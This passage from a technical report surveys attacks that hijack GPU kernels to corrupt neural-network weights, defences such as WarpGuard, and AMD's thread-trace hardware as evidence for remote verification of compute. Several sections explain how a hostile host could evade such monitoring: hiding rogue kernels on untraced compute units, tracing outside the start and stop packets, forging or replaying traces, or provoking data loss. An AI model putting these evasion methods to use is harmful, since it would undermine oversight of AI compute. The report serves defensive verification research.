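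They tried two versions of the attack. With code injection they could set weights to any value and chose large ones. With code reuse they could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new value. Both versions changed only the first layer of the model:

| Model | Accuracy before | Code injection, 10% of the layer's weights | Code reuse, all of the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.83% |
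| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 88.54% |

The first two models sort images into ten classes, so guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. Code reuse damaged the Vision Transformer less because the available fragment happened to write small numbers, close to the original weights.

The fragments came from library code that NVIDIA loads with every CUDA program. Guo and colleagues found 52 usable ones, too few for arbitrary computation. In *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) counted 278 in a newer CUDA version of the same library, working on a Quadro T400, a small workstation GPU of the Turing generation. They also found a way to use fragments that do not load their own return address. The larger set and this technique together were enough to perform any computation. They assumed that the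 GPU could refuse to run data as code, which current GPUs cannot do. An execute-permission bit would therefore stop code injection but not this attack.

NVIDIA offers two older defences. The first, a stack canary, is a secret value placed between a function's arrays and its return address. The function checks this value before it returns. Roels and colleagues found that NVIDIA's compiler leaves the canary out of functions whose arrays are all small. A failed check stops the kernel but not the CPU program, which can go on launching kernels with the same secret. The second, address randomisation, moves code to an unpredictable place. Guo and colleagues found that it never moved the library with the fragments. Roels and colleagues found that the library did move, but by the same distance as all the other code, which they consider little more than a nuisance for an attacker. *PIMROP* (November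 2026), a study of code reuse on memory chips that contain processors, still described GPUs as having no deployed defences against such attacks.

Park and others published an earlier attack on neural networks in 2021. According to Guo and colleagues, Park's group tested it on two consumer GPUs from before Volta, the GTX 950 and GTX 1050. *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this "mind control attack" as starting with an overflow that replaces a function pointer or return address, which gives the attacker control of the kernel. The attacker then searches for the model and degrades it. A doctoral thesis on the same attack, *Research on security of GPU memory in deep learning systems* (2021), demonstrates it against the DjiNN inference server and reports that it worked with three machine-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow. The predictions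 became no better than random guesses.

A compromised kernel can also attack the CPU process that launched it, because recent NVIDIA drivers on Linux let kernels access that process's memory by default. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues used this feature to take over the CPU side of PyTorch and Chrome. An attacker who did this could then tamper with software that collects a trace inside the same process, even on an honest host.

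### Why the hash still matches

As on a CPU, the load-time hash still matches because the attack happens after trusted code computes the hash. The saved return address does not exist at that point, because a thread writes that address only when it calls a function.

Hashing the code again after the run would help in only one case:

| What the attacker changes | Hash at load | Second hash after the run | Complete branch trace |
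|---|---|---|---|
| Return address, to reuse existing code | matches | matches | shows a return to the wrong place |
| Return address, to run injected data | matches | matches | shows a return to an address outside the code |
| Code, after loading | matches | differs, unless the attacker restores it | differs only if the path changes |
| Model weights, by a direct overflow | matches | matches | may look normal |

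A hash of local memory would not help either, since its correct contents change with every function call. The verifier needs a record of each return's destination, or something on the GPU has to check the return before it happens. Lindenmeier and colleagues took the first approach and detected a reproduction of Guo's attack in a software trace.

In the image-recognition attack, the attacker controlled the kernel only during the malicious request. Afterwards, the service ran the expected kernels along their normal paths, but with the wrong weights. A verifier who traced only a sample of requests could therefore miss the hijack and see only normal traces.

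### How common the exposure is

These demonstrations relied on bugs that the researchers planted or assumed. Guo and colleagues found no exploitable overflow in the machine-learning frameworks they used, although they did not set out to find one. They cite a study of 175 GPU programs that found 13 overflows in seven of them. Roh and colleagues mention several memory bugs reported in NVIDIA's own kernel libraries.

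An attacker can use an overflow bug to hijack a kernel only if the kernel keeps a return address or a function pointer in memory that the overflow can reach. Guo and colleagues report that cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's libraries for linear algebra and neural networks, almost never save return addresses to memory. Roels and colleagues found no self-contained code fragments in either library or in PyTorch's, but 606 in TensorFlow's.

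In *WarpGuard* (2026), Igor Santos-Grueiro examined a wider range of code. The paper presents a control-flow integrity system unrelated to Lindenmeier's system of the same name. The study works on SASS, the final machine code, because only that code shows what an attacker could corrupt. For example, the compiler may remove a function call and its return by copying the function's body into the kernel.

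The 77 artifacts in the collection are compiled GPU programs and libraries. They contain 51,621 control-flow sites, of which 1,343 are returns and 160 are indirect calls or jumps. Only these returns and indirect calls or jumps, about 3% of the sites, take their destination from a value that changes at run time. The other sites include direct branches, whose destination is part of the code.

In a separate audit of the artifacts, 86 of 125 classifications had no such destination. Another 22 had only returns, four had only indirect calls or jumps, and 13 had both. In more than two thirds of the cases, a memory bug could therefore still corrupt data, but there was no dynamic target to redirect. These shares do not estimate the exposure of GPU code in general, because the collection includes programs built for the tests, and Santos-Grueiro did not try to measure how common attacks are.

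Even 1,343 is too high a count of exploitable returns, because an attacker can use a return only if the compiled code saves the return address to memory, the bug can reach that memory, and the function loads the corrupted value back before returning. Santos-Grueiro searched existing third-party binaries and found places where return addresses pass through writable memory, but no case in which an attacker could demonstrably reach and divert one.

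### Checking each jump as it happens

Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard inserts checks into a kernel's machine code when the program loads. It trusts the CPU program, the driver and the GPU's firmware, and assumes that the kernel is buggy but not malicious. For returns, it works as follows:

1. Before a function call, the added code records the expected return address, the place of the call, the thread and how deeply the calls are nested. It also stores a token computed from these values with a secret key.
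2. Just before the return, it reads the address that the thread is about to use.
3. It verifies the token and compares the address with the record.
4. If anything differs, it stops the kernel before the jump.

The key is necessary because the records are stored in ordinary GPU memory, where an attacker who could overwrite the return address might also change a plain copy of it to match. But current GPUs have no protected place for this kind of software to keep a secret, so the design assumes that the bug being exploited does not let the attacker read the key.

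For each indirect call or jump, WarpGuard uses the binary to list the destinations that instruction may use. It rejects all others, including functions that are legitimate elsewhere in the program. Most lists contain a single destination. In the 45 with more than one, an attacker could still switch between permitted functions, and Santos-Grueiro counts 94 such alternatives. The checks run separately for each thread by default, so they can catch one diverted thread even when the other 31 run normally.

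WarpGuard cannot always determine from the binary where an indirect jump may go. It marks such a site as unsupported and does not count it as protected. Allowing every destination would raise the reported coverage but leave the jump open to attack. WarpGuard found usable lists of allowed destinations for 154 entries and none for 15. Only 31 of the 77 artifacts had any protected sites. An operator can refuse to run a program with unsupported sites or accept the risk. A verifier reading a trace would also lack a list of allowed destinations for those sites.

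WarpGuard performed 52.2 million checks across the test runs, 38.3 million on returns and 13.9 million on indirect calls and jumps. Each execution counts separately, so a few frequently executed functions can account for many of the checks. All 20 benign test programs with active checks still ran correctly.

The attacks are tested in a separate set of 77 cases, some of which only document the system's limits. Santos-Grueiro ran each attack three times. Without protection, the attack had to reach its goal. In observe-only mode, WarpGuard had to record the violation. With enforcement on, it had to stop the kernel before the false jump. It did so for every attack that counted as protected, including one adapted from Guo and colleagues' published code and one that diverted a single thread of a warp. Most tests ran on an RTX 4070 laptop GPU. A set of 24 attack tests also passed on three other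 GPUs, including an H100.

WarpGuard had an overhead of 799.7% to 927.6% on workloads that took at least 50 milliseconds, so a one-second job would take nine or ten seconds. Nearly all of this came from NVBit, an NVIDIA research tool that inserts calls to extra functions into SASS. In a breakdown of the overhead, each part of the checking logic added less than 1.3%. On two short test kernels, NVBit alone made the run about 99 times as long. Another version of WarpGuard avoids these calls by patching the machine code in advance. It found sites it could protect in 17 of 59 compiled kernel files, but only for one GPU generation, and Santos-Grueiro has not measured its overhead on larger programs.

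WarpGuard also produces no evidence for a remote verifier. It keeps counters and a record of the first violation in memory that the attacker may be able to change, and Santos-Grueiro treats them only as diagnostic information. A hostile host could load the kernel without the checks.

An operator who only wants to prevent hijacking may be able to do so with less overhead by stopping the overflow itself. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects memory corruption on NVIDIA GPUs with an average slowdown of 13% across 44 programs, including two Llama language models. This approach can also catch an overflow that directly overwrites the weights, which a check on jumps would miss.

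### What a trace says about a regular kernel

The scarcity of returns and indirect jumps makes many kernels hard to hijack, but it also limits what a trace can prove about them. The following loop computes one entry of a matrix–vector product, the basic operation of a neural network. W holds the weights and x the input:

```
1         s = 0, j = 0
2  loop:  s = s + W[i][j] * x[j]
3         j = j + 1
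4         if j < n, jump to loop
5         y[i] = s
```

If n is 4, the jump on line 4 is taken three times and then not taken, so a trace unit records the bits 1 1 1 0, whatever the weights and input. All 32 threads of a warp also branch the same way, because n is the same for each of them. The conditional entropy H(T | n) of the trace T is therefore zero, so a verifier who knows n can write down the trace of a correct run before it happens.

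Real kernels are longer, but many seem to be like this. Lindenmeier and colleagues call branches that depend on run-time data "extremely rare" in GPU code, because programmers avoid them for speed, and found none in the programs they tested. Guo and colleagues say that threads rarely diverge in neural networks. This is weaker evidence, because all the threads of a warp can take one side of a branch for one input and the other side for another. Compilers also often remove short branches, so the trace of a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero may not show which numbers were negative.

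An operator could therefore load the wrong model into a regular kernel, or give it the wrong input, without changing the trace. Running the wrong kernel can also leave the trace unchanged. If someone replaced the multiplication on line 2 with an addition, the bits would still be 1 1 1 0. A hash of the code would reveal this change, but not a swap between two approved kernels. To detect a swap, the verifier needs a launch record and a rule about which kernel belongs at that point in the program. To detect the wrong model or input, it needs separate hashes of the weights and inputs.

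The same regularity makes a trace good at detecting hijacks. If a kernel has only one correct path for a given n, any other path is suspicious, and the verifier needs no large table of acceptable runs. The trace also shows how many times the loop ran, so it would expose a run that stopped early. It can support the claim that a known kernel ran to completion without diversion, but not that the kernel used a particular model.

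Some GPU code is less regular. Santos-Grueiro found several kinds of public projects whose kernels choose functions at run time. PPL-CUDA-SMC picks functions from a table in GPU memory. NVIDIA's Fourier-transform library, cuFFT, can call functions that its users supply. Dr.Jit generates tables of functions to call, and GooFit, a package for fitting statistical models, has kernels with real returns. When Santos-Grueiro corrupted an entry in PPL-CUDA-SMC's table, the kernel ran the wrong function when unprotected, but WarpGuard stopped the attack.

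A trace of such code carries much more information. SV-Sim and DM-Sim, two simulators of quantum circuits, send the GPU a function pointer for each operation in the circuit. Santos-Grueiro identified 38 possible functions, so a record of one call can carry up to log₂ 38, or about 5.2 bits. The sequence of calls would largely reveal which circuit the GPU simulated. WarpGuard's check only establishes that each function is one of the 38. With a trace, a verifier who knows the intended circuit could also detect whether an attacker had swapped one permitted operation for another.

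## AMD's thread trace, a trace unit already inside a GPU

AMD's thread trace, called SQTT in driver code, is a hardware execution trace for GPUs. According to *Using thread trace*, the guide for AMD's profiling tool, it records the "exact thread or wave execution path" with near cycle-accurate timing. The guide lists support for the MI200, MI300 and MI350 series of data-centre GPUs and for several generations of Radeon graphics cards. People often say that GPUs have no such trace, which is accurate for what NVIDIA makes public. Anyone tracing a kernel's path on an NVIDIA GPU therefore has to do it in software. NVIDIA's own tool for tracing inside a kernel, IKET, reserves room for extra instructions while the compiler builds the kernel, then fills that room with recording code for the traced run, as Huang, Tan and colleagues explain in *XTRACE* (2026). Lindenmeier and colleagues also insert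 recording code into the kernel.

A hardware trace also leaves the kernel's code unchanged. Huang and colleagues compared three kernels for large language models with and without IKET. In the worst cases, only 13–48% of the instructions in the traced version matched the original, because the code IKET added had changed the compiler's decisions. The traced version would not match a verifier's hash of the original kernel. Thread trace records the original program, so the load-time hash still applies.

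### From the command queue to a list of instructions

AMD built thread trace to help programmers find out why a kernel is slow. A profiling library on the CPU controls it. AMD's *SQ Thread Trace (SQTT) workflow with AQLprofile* (2026) describes how the library traces one kernel:

1. It intercepts the kernel's launch on the way to the GPU.
2. It sets up a buffer for the trace and prepares command packets that start the trace, stop it and read it out.
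3. It puts the start packet into the command queue ahead of the kernel and the stop packet behind it.
4. While the kernel runs, the hardware writes tokens, which are compact records of events, to the buffer in GPU memory.
5. The library collects the buffer and passes it to a decoder on the CPU.

For each wave on the traced compute unit, the decoder lists the instructions in the order they ran. Each entry contains the instruction's type, the clock cycle in which the wave first tried to execute it, how long it took and how much of that time it was stalled. The types include memory accesses, vector arithmetic (one operation on every thread's data) and scalar arithmetic (one operation for the whole wave). Branches have two types, taken and not taken. AMD's *rocprofiler-sdk/experimental/thread-trace/trace_decoder_types.h Source File* defines the record formats.

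For the matrix–vector loop with n = 4, the list would contain the loads and the arithmetic four times. The branch entries would be taken, taken, taken and not taken, which a CPU trace unit would record as 1 1 1 0. The entries in between add a little information about the code, because their types would change if someone replaced one of the loads with arithmetic. Replacing the multiplication with an addition would not change the types, since both are vector arithmetic. The list does not contain the weights or the input.

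Like Intel's decoder, AMD's needs a copy of the code. Without one, it can still list instructions but not their addresses, according to AMD's programming reference, *Thread trace*. AMD's *ROCprof Trace Decoder and thread trace APIs* explains that addresses may also be missing because the trace started in the middle of a kernel or the hardware dropped some data. AMD's runtime library also launches kernels of its own, and the profiling library does not always receive their code. A verifier would have to decide in advance whether to tolerate these gaps, since unapproved code could leave the same kind. AMD's tool saves the code it used next to the raw trace, so a verifier can hash that copy and compare it with the approved version. A match only helps if the GPU ran the same code as the saved copy.

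A branch entry applies to the whole wave, which has 64 threads on the MI300 series. When some threads hold negative numbers and others don't, the list contains both arms of the branch but does not show which threads took each. AMD has partly addressed this on GPUs with its gfx12 design or later. For each change to the active mask, an optional setting records the instruction that changed it, the time, and the number of active threads in the new mask. The MI300X has an older design, so requesting this setting on it returns an error.

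Even with the setting on, the trace records only the number of threads, not which ones. If 12 threads in a wave of 32 hold negative numbers, 225,792,840 different masks fit the record. The verifier could still detect a hijack, but couldn't identify the diverted thread. An AMD wave has a single program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. If an attacker diverts one thread, the wave has to execute that thread's instructions too, and they end up in the list.

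*LEO* (Xia and Mellor-Crummey, 2026) describes a different facility in the MI300 series that does record complete masks. At regular intervals, dedicated hardware picks one active wave in every compute unit on the chip and records its current instruction and active mask. However, each sample captures a single moment, not an execution path.

### One compute unit at a time

AMD groups compute units into shader engines, and thread trace can record instructions on only one compute unit in each engine. The MI300X, a widely used data-centre model, has eight chiplets, each with 38 compute units in four engines, for a total of 304 units and 32 engines. The operator can trace one unit in every engine at once, but AMD strongly recommends tracing a single engine to avoid losing data.

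| Setting on an MI300X | Compute units traced | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One engine, as AMD recommends | 1 | 0.33% |
| All 32 engines | 32 | 10.5% |

A small kernel may run normally without placing any waves on the traced unit, which leaves the trace empty. AMD's tool traces only the first launch of each kernel unless the operator asks for others. In an attack like the one on the image-recognition service, the malicious request could arrive after thousands of ordinary ones, when the tool was no longer tracing.

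In the released version of the tool, the buffer can be between 1 MB and 2 GB, and AMD gives 96 MB as a typical size. AMD gives only rough speeds for the trace. The hardware produces it at gigabytes per second, and the decoder processes it at megabytes per second. At 1 GB/s, a 96 MB buffer fills in about a tenth of a second and a 2 GB buffer in two seconds. All the traced engines share the buffer, so if 32 engines each produced 1 GB/s, they would fill 96 MB in three milliseconds.

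Keeping the trace for longer makes storage and decoding difficult. At 1 GB/s, one day of tracing produces 86 terabytes. A decoder running at 100 MB/s would need ten days to process that, so a verifier would need ten decoders to keep up with one GPU, even while tracing only a fraction of it. AMD advises developers to save the trace and decode it after the program ends, which works for a kernel that runs for milliseconds.

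When the buffer overflows or the trace exceeds the available memory bandwidth, the decoder reports a "data lost" event, the counterpart of the overflow packet in Intel's Processor Trace. A busy kernel can cause this loss without any attacker, so a verifier that rejects every trace with lost data will also reject honest runs. If the verifier accepts such traces, an attacker has a reason to cause the loss on purpose, for instance by flooding the memory system at the right moment. AMD suggests using a larger buffer and tracing fewer engines, but tracing fewer engines reduces coverage further.

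A newer development version of AMD's *Using thread trace* adds a mode that comes closer to what a verifier needs. The trace runs continuously rather than only around chosen kernels, and software on the CPU picks out the interesting launches afterwards. The raw trace can therefore include kernels that nobody selected in advance. The mode works on the MI300 and MI350 series, but only with a single engine per GPU. It also uses six buffers in the host's memory, which take up 2.3 GB per traced GPU at that version's typical size of 384 MB each.

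### The chance of catching a rogue block

Tracing a small part of the chip might be enough if a verifier only wants to know whether anything unapproved ran. Suppose that n rogue blocks run on an MI300X. They may belong to an unapproved kernel or to an approved one that an attacker has hijacked. Suppose also that each block lands on a random compute unit, independently of the others. If the trace covers k of the 304 units, the chance that it records at least one rogue block is

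P = 1 − (1 − k/304)ⁿ.

| Rogue blocks (n) | One unit traced | One unit traced in every engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 67% |
| 100 | 28% | above 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

With one unit traced, the chance passes 50% at 211 blocks. That is a modest number for a GPU; the kernel that took the absolute values of a million numbers had 3,907 blocks, or about 13 for each compute unit. The formula probably underestimates the chance for a kernel this large, because the hardware assigns blocks to units as they become free, which spreads the blocks over the chip. Detection also assumes that the trace was running and lost no data, and that the rogue block differs visibly from an approved one.

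On an honest host, an outsider who hijacks a kernel through malicious input has little control over which compute unit runs it, so the random model is a fair approximation. The attacker can still keep n small, since one corrupted block may be enough to change a model's weights.

A hostile host would keep rogue blocks off the traced unit rather than place them at random. It knows which unit is traced because it has to configure the trace, and AMD's `HSA_CU_MASK` setting lets it restrict a program to chosen compute units. AMD's guide suggests this setting to developers who get an empty trace, so that they can steer waves onto the traced unit. A dishonest operator could instead use it to run the approved kernel on the traced unit and the rogue kernel on the other 303, losing only 0.33% of the GPU's computing power. If the trace covered one unit in every engine, the operator would lose 10.5%,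 which it might still accept.

The host also controls the number of blocks. A single block can loop for hours and still count as one in the formula. The host can also launch the rogue kernel before the start packet or after the stop packet, when no unit is being traced. Choosing the traced unit at random helps only if the host learns the choice too late to move its work, but in the present design the host has to know the choice before tracing begins.

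### Who could forge the trace

Host software handles every step of AMD's thread trace, from the start packet to the decoder. In DragonFly BSD's *radv sqtt*, a copy of code from an open-source graphics driver, the driver writes the trace buffer's address and size into GPU registers. It uses other registers to select which processor to trace and which kinds of token to leave out. AMD's documentation of thread trace does not describe a signature, a challenge from a verifier or a buffer that the host cannot change.

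A thread trace alone cannot prove what a GPU ran if the host is hostile. The host could point the trace at an idle unit, exclude the tokens that would reveal the work it wants to hide, edit the buffer afterwards or resend an old trace.

To change that, firmware that the host cannot alter would have to choose which units to trace, keep tracing on, and protect and sign the buffer. AMD could perhaps add such firmware to the existing trace hardware, but thread trace would still cover only one compute unit per engine.

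If the host is honest, the driver and the profiling library are part of the trusted computing base, and the trace is good evidence about the unit it covers. It could expose a hijack like those demonstrated on NVIDIA GPUs if a diverted wave ran on that unit.

However, AMD's profiling library runs in the same process as the program it traces, and in one mode the program pauses and resumes the trace by calling functions. An attacker who took over that process, as Roh and colleagues did from a kernel on NVIDIA hardware, could pause the trace before doing anything suspicious.

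Kernels can also write their own values into the trace with a special instruction. A verifier could give the kernel a random challenge to write, which would help to date the trace. But a hijacked kernel could write the same value, and a hostile host could insert it into an old trace. The trace formats mark values that come from the trap handler, a privileged routine that deals with errors and interruptions on the GPU. If the trap handler wrote the challenge, a hijacked kernel on an honest host would have a harder time faking it.

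### Cost, reference values and launches

AMD's guides give no percentage for the slowdown from thread trace. The default tracing method makes traced kernels run one after another, so a program that normally overlaps its kernels can't do so while they are traced. An option makes untraced kernels run one after another too. AMD recommends the continuous mode for measuring the gaps between kernels, because it does not intercept launches and so delays them less, but it uses some of the bandwidth of the PCIe connection between the CPU and GPU.

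The verifier can derive the permitted paths from the kernel's machine code, as with a CPU trace. The timings are harder to use. AMD lists many innocent causes of delay, including busy hardware, instructions missing from the cache and competition from other waves, so a slowdown does not necessarily mean that a rogue kernel is running alongside. A range of plausible timings from repeated runs would be a more realistic reference than one exact value.

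The verifier does not need all this detail for a record of launches. Thread trace can also run in a reduced mode that records when each wave starts and ends, but not its instructions. A start event includes the kernel's entry address, the time and the compute unit's number. AMD restricts the instruction lists to the traced unit but states no such restriction for these events, so they appear to cover the whole engine.

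The volume of data is much smaller. On an MI300X, the kernel with 3,907 blocks of 256 threads has 15,628 waves. Each wave produces a start and an end event, and each decoded event is 32 bytes, so the events take up about 1 MB. If an honest operator traced all 32 engines and lost no data, they might get a hardware record of every kernel that ran, without relying on the CPU program's record of what it launched. Entry addresses would reveal an unapproved kernel, but not an approved one that had been hijacked.

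### Intel's GPUs

Intel GPUs also have observation hardware, but it takes samples and does not record a path. Chegondi (2025), an Intel engineer, describes it in a Linux driver patch, *[PATCH v9 2/8] drm/xe/uapi*. Intel introduced the feature with its Ponte Vecchio data-centre GPU and kept it in Xe2 and later generations. At fixed intervals of 251 to 1,757 clock cycles, the hardware checks whether the execution units are stalled. It counts stalls by reason at each instruction address and sums the counts across a group of units. By default, only privileged software can read the result, and the driver returns an error if the hardware has dropped data because a buffer was full.

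An address in these counts indicates that the GPU reached that instruction. The counts don't show the order in which instructions ran or which thread ran them, and a short piece of rogue code could run between two samples and be missed. Xia and Mellor-Crummey cite Intel's estimate of about 10% overhead at the shortest recommended sampling period, 100 microseconds.

For finer detail, Intel's *GTPin* can observe individual instructions on the GPU by adding measuring code to the kernel's binary. A full record of a kernel's path therefore has to come from software on Intel's GPUs, as it does on NVIDIA's.

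## How much trace data a data-centre GPU would produce

AMD's thread trace covers one compute unit per engine. A trace unit in every SM would close that gap, but the GPU would have to get rid of far more data. NVIDIA has not published such a unit, so the amount has to be estimated, starting from the number of branches that warps execute:

branches per second = SMs × schedulers per SM × clock rate × share of issue slots used × share of instructions that branch

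An SM has four schedulers, and each can start one instruction for one warp per clock cycle. This opportunity is called an issue slot, and it goes to waste when none of the scheduler's warps is ready. The SXM5 version of the H100 has 132 SMs, according to NVIDIA (2022). Suppose that it runs at 1.7 GHz, that it uses half of its slots, and that 5% of its instructions are branches:

132 × 4 × 1.7 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 22 billion branches per second

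Each branch covers a whole warp. Intel's scheme records a conditional branch in one bit, but the verifier also needs to know which warp the bit belongs to. An SM holds at most 64 warps at a time, so a 6-bit tag is enough if each SM has its own stream. Lindenmeier and colleagues use a much larger 16-byte record containing the position in the code, the SM, the warp and the active mask.

| Record | Data rate | Share of memory bandwidth | Share of PCIe bandwidth, one direction | One GPU, one day | 10,000 GPUs, one day |
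|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.8 GB/s | 0.08% | 4% | 242 TB | 2.4 EB |
| 1 bit and a 6-bit tag | 20 GB/s | 0.6% | 31% | 1.7 PB | 17 EB |
| 16 bytes | 360 GB/s | 11% | 560% | 31 PB | 310 EB |

An exabyte (EB) is a million terabytes. The shares are based on NVIDIA's figures of 3.35 TB/s for the H100's memory bandwidth and 64 GB/s in each direction for PCIe.

Existing CPUs can produce trace data at about the smallest of these rates. A single Intel core can produce hundreds of megabytes of trace per second, according to the Linux manual page *perf-intel-pt(1)*. At 300 MB/s per core, nine cores would produce about as much as the whole GPU would at one bit per branch. The GPU could write the 16-byte records to its own memory but could not send them to the CPU as fast as it produced them.

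### Measured values

The half and the 5% are guesses, and both vary a lot between kernels. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled language models on an H100. In one matrix multiplication, which processed long prompts for Llama-3-8B, each warp started an instruction every 20.85 cycles on average. The matrix kernels kept about nine warps on each SM, so together the warps started about 0.43 instructions per cycle, or 11% of the possible four. Kernels of this type can still keep the GPU's arithmetic hardware almost fully busy, because one matrix instruction takes many cycles to finish. When the models generated text one token at a time, the warps spent most of their time waiting for memory and started even fewer instructions per cycle.

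Other kernels come closer to the assumptions or exceed them. *Performance Analysis and Optimization of 3D Generative Diffusion Models across GPU Architectures* (2026) examines a model that generates MRI scans. On a V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the model's main kernel started 2.38 instructions per cycle, filling about 60% of the slots. On an A100, about 7% of its instructions were control instructions, a category that probably includes more than branches. An H100 that matched both figures would execute about 38 billion branches per second.

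For matrix multiplication, the branches can also be counted from the structure of the loop. The largest matrix instruction on the H100 multiplies a 64 × 16 block by a 16 × 256 block, which takes 524,288 arithmetic operations. NVIDIA puts the chip's peak at about 1,000 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so it can complete about 1.9 billion of these instructions per second. Four warps issue each instruction together, according to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025). If the loop contains four matrix instructions and then one jump back to the start, each warp takes one branch for every four instructions. The four warps together therefore take one branch per instruction, which is again about 1.9 billion per second.

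| Case | Slots used | Branch share | Branches per second | 1 bit | With 6-bit tag | 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 50% | 5% | 22 billion | 2.8 GB/s | 20 GB/s | 360 GB/s |
| Highest measured values | 60% | 7% | 38 billion | 4.7 GB/s | 33 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Matrix multiplication, measured slots | 11% | 5% | 4.9 billion | 0.6 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s | 79 GB/s |
| Matrix multiplication, main loop only | – | – | 1.9 billion | 0.2 GB/s | 1.7 GB/s | 30 GB/s |

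The last row is probably too low for a real kernel, since it counts only the main loop. For example, a warp that repeatedly checks whether its data has arrived takes an extra jump for every failed check.

One bit per branch is also optimistic. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, built a trace encoder for RISC-V processors. With the same hardware and settings, it produced between 0.21 and 4.90 bits per executed instruction, depending on the program. The H100 estimate works out at only 0.05. CPU programs tend to branch more often than GPU kernels, but a real trace must also include the addresses of indirect jumps, packet boundaries and regular synchronisation points where a decoder can start. If a GPU trace took as many bits per instruction as Weiss and Schulz measured, an H100 using half its slots would produce 12 to 275 GB/s.

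Divergence would increase the data rate. If one branch in ten split its warp and needed a 32-bit mask, the average record would grow from 1 bit to 4.2 bits, and the rate from 2.8 to 12 GB/s. However, short branches that the compiler removes need no record. *Characterizing Warp Divergence from Pascal to Blackwell* (2026) warns that these can include the branch a researcher meant to measure.

### A trace that someone recorded

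Lindenmeier and colleagues counted the records that their software trace produced on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded board. The largest count they give is 2.52 billion, for the benchmark `md` from the SPECaccel suite. At 16 bytes each, those records take up about 40 GB, five times the board's memory. An H100 executing 22 billion branches per second would reach the same count in about 0.11 seconds.

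Their trace has one record for each basic block a warp enters, which is not quite one per branch. If each record took one bit, the 40 GB would shrink to 315 MB. Most of the volume therefore comes from the record format, which suits software because each record can be interpreted on its own.

Trace size varied even more among the AI models tested than among the kernels above. Six of the eight models produced between 1,700 and 42,000 records per kernel launch, or at most 0.7 MB. An object detector produced 1.2 million, and a model that sharpens images produced 3.2 million. A limit on trace size that suits one model may therefore be far too small for another on the same GPU.

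### Smaller records and what they omit

These figures assume one entry per warp. With one entry per thread, the 16-byte format would produce up to 11.5 TB/s, more than three times the H100's memory bandwidth. Per-warp entries give the verifier the same information, as long as they include the active mask whenever threads in the warp diverge.

The hardware could also reduce the data that warp tags add by collecting 64 branch bits for each warp before writing them out with one 6-bit tag. Then 70 bits would cover 64 branches, and the tagged rate would fall from 20 to 3.1 GB/s. An SM would need 512 bytes of extra storage for its 64 warps. The trace would no longer show how the branches of different warps interleaved, but the verifier doesn't need that to check each warp's path.

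Regular kernels allow much stronger compression. A loop that runs 4,096 times produces 4,095 ones and a zero, which the hardware could replace with a count. However, an attacker who controls a kernel can make its branches irregular, which may overflow a trace buffer sized for normal runs. Compression also makes lost data more harmful. Weiss and Schulz point out that the decoder must keep an exact copy of the encoder's internal state, so after any gap the two must resynchronise at a defined point.

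A more drastic method merges the paths of all the warps in a kernel into one graph, in which each edge has a count of how often any warp took it. A thousand warps on the same path then need no more edges than one warp. *Owl* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find places where secret data affects how a GPU program runs. Its traces ranged from 0.02 MB for simple PyTorch functions to 250 MB for RSA encryption. An image encoder with 128,000 threads produced about 200 MB of trace data.

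Owl also stores the memory addresses that each thread used, which cause most of the trace's growth. In the image encoder, every new thread accessed new addresses, so the trace grew in proportion to the image. A control-flow verifier can leave the addresses out. A control-flow graph with 1,000 edges and an 8-byte counter for each edge takes 8 KB, however long the kernel runs.

The merged graph still reveals a jump that no correct run could make, but it can hide a wrong combination of permitted jumps. Suppose two places in a kernel, A and B, call the same function. An attacker makes one warp that came from A return to B, and another that came from B return to A. All the edges and counts match those of a correct run. Owl stores the previous edge along with each edge, but this exposes the swap only if the function is a single basic block. Owl merges the records on the CPU, after the GPU has sent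 those of every warp, so merging saves storage but not PCIe bandwidth. Saving bandwidth would require keeping the counters on the GPU.

Lindenmeier and colleagues can also choose to record only the start of each function. If the compiler has merged all of a kernel's functions into one, each warp then produces a single record. For the kernel that took the absolute values of a million numbers, this would be 31,256 records, or 0.5 MB. But an attacker who reuses code often jumps into the middle of a function, which may leave no record.

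Recording only the jumps that an attacker can redirect would be better for catching hijacks. Some Intel processors have a comparable setting, which drops the taken/not-taken bits and keeps the targets of indirect jumps. It also keeps returns if the operator turns off their compression. Jumps that an attacker can redirect were only about 3% of the sites that Santos-Grueiro counted, although their share of executed branches may differ. This trace would show a return to the wrong place but not how many times a loop ran, so a kernel that stopped early could go undetected.

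Sampling reduces the volume without changing the format. If the GPU traced a random 1% of launches, the average rate would fall from 2.8 GB/s to 28 MB/s. Sampling is better at detecting a long unapproved computation than a brief attack. An attacker who hijacks one launch would escape notice 99% of the time, but if a job made 1,000 unapproved launches, the GPU would almost certainly trace at least one of them, unless the host could predict which launches would be traced.

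### Hashing on the chip

The GPU could also hash the trace and send only the result, as C-FLAT does on a CPU. A single running hash for the whole GPU would not work, because the order in which warps execute varies between runs. A scheduler switches to another warp when the current one waits for memory, and the length of the wait depends on the caches and on what other warps are doing. Zhao and colleagues leave this order out of their analysis because it varies with the hardware and the user's settings. If two warps take two branches each, the four events can occur in six orders, and each order gives a different hash. If 64 warps take one branch each, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

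Keeping a separate hash for each warp avoids this, because the order of branches within a warp stays the same however the scheduler interleaves warps. At the end, the GPU can sort the hashes by block number and by the warp's position in the block, then hash the list into one 32-byte value. It should not sort them by SM, because a block may run on a different SM next time.

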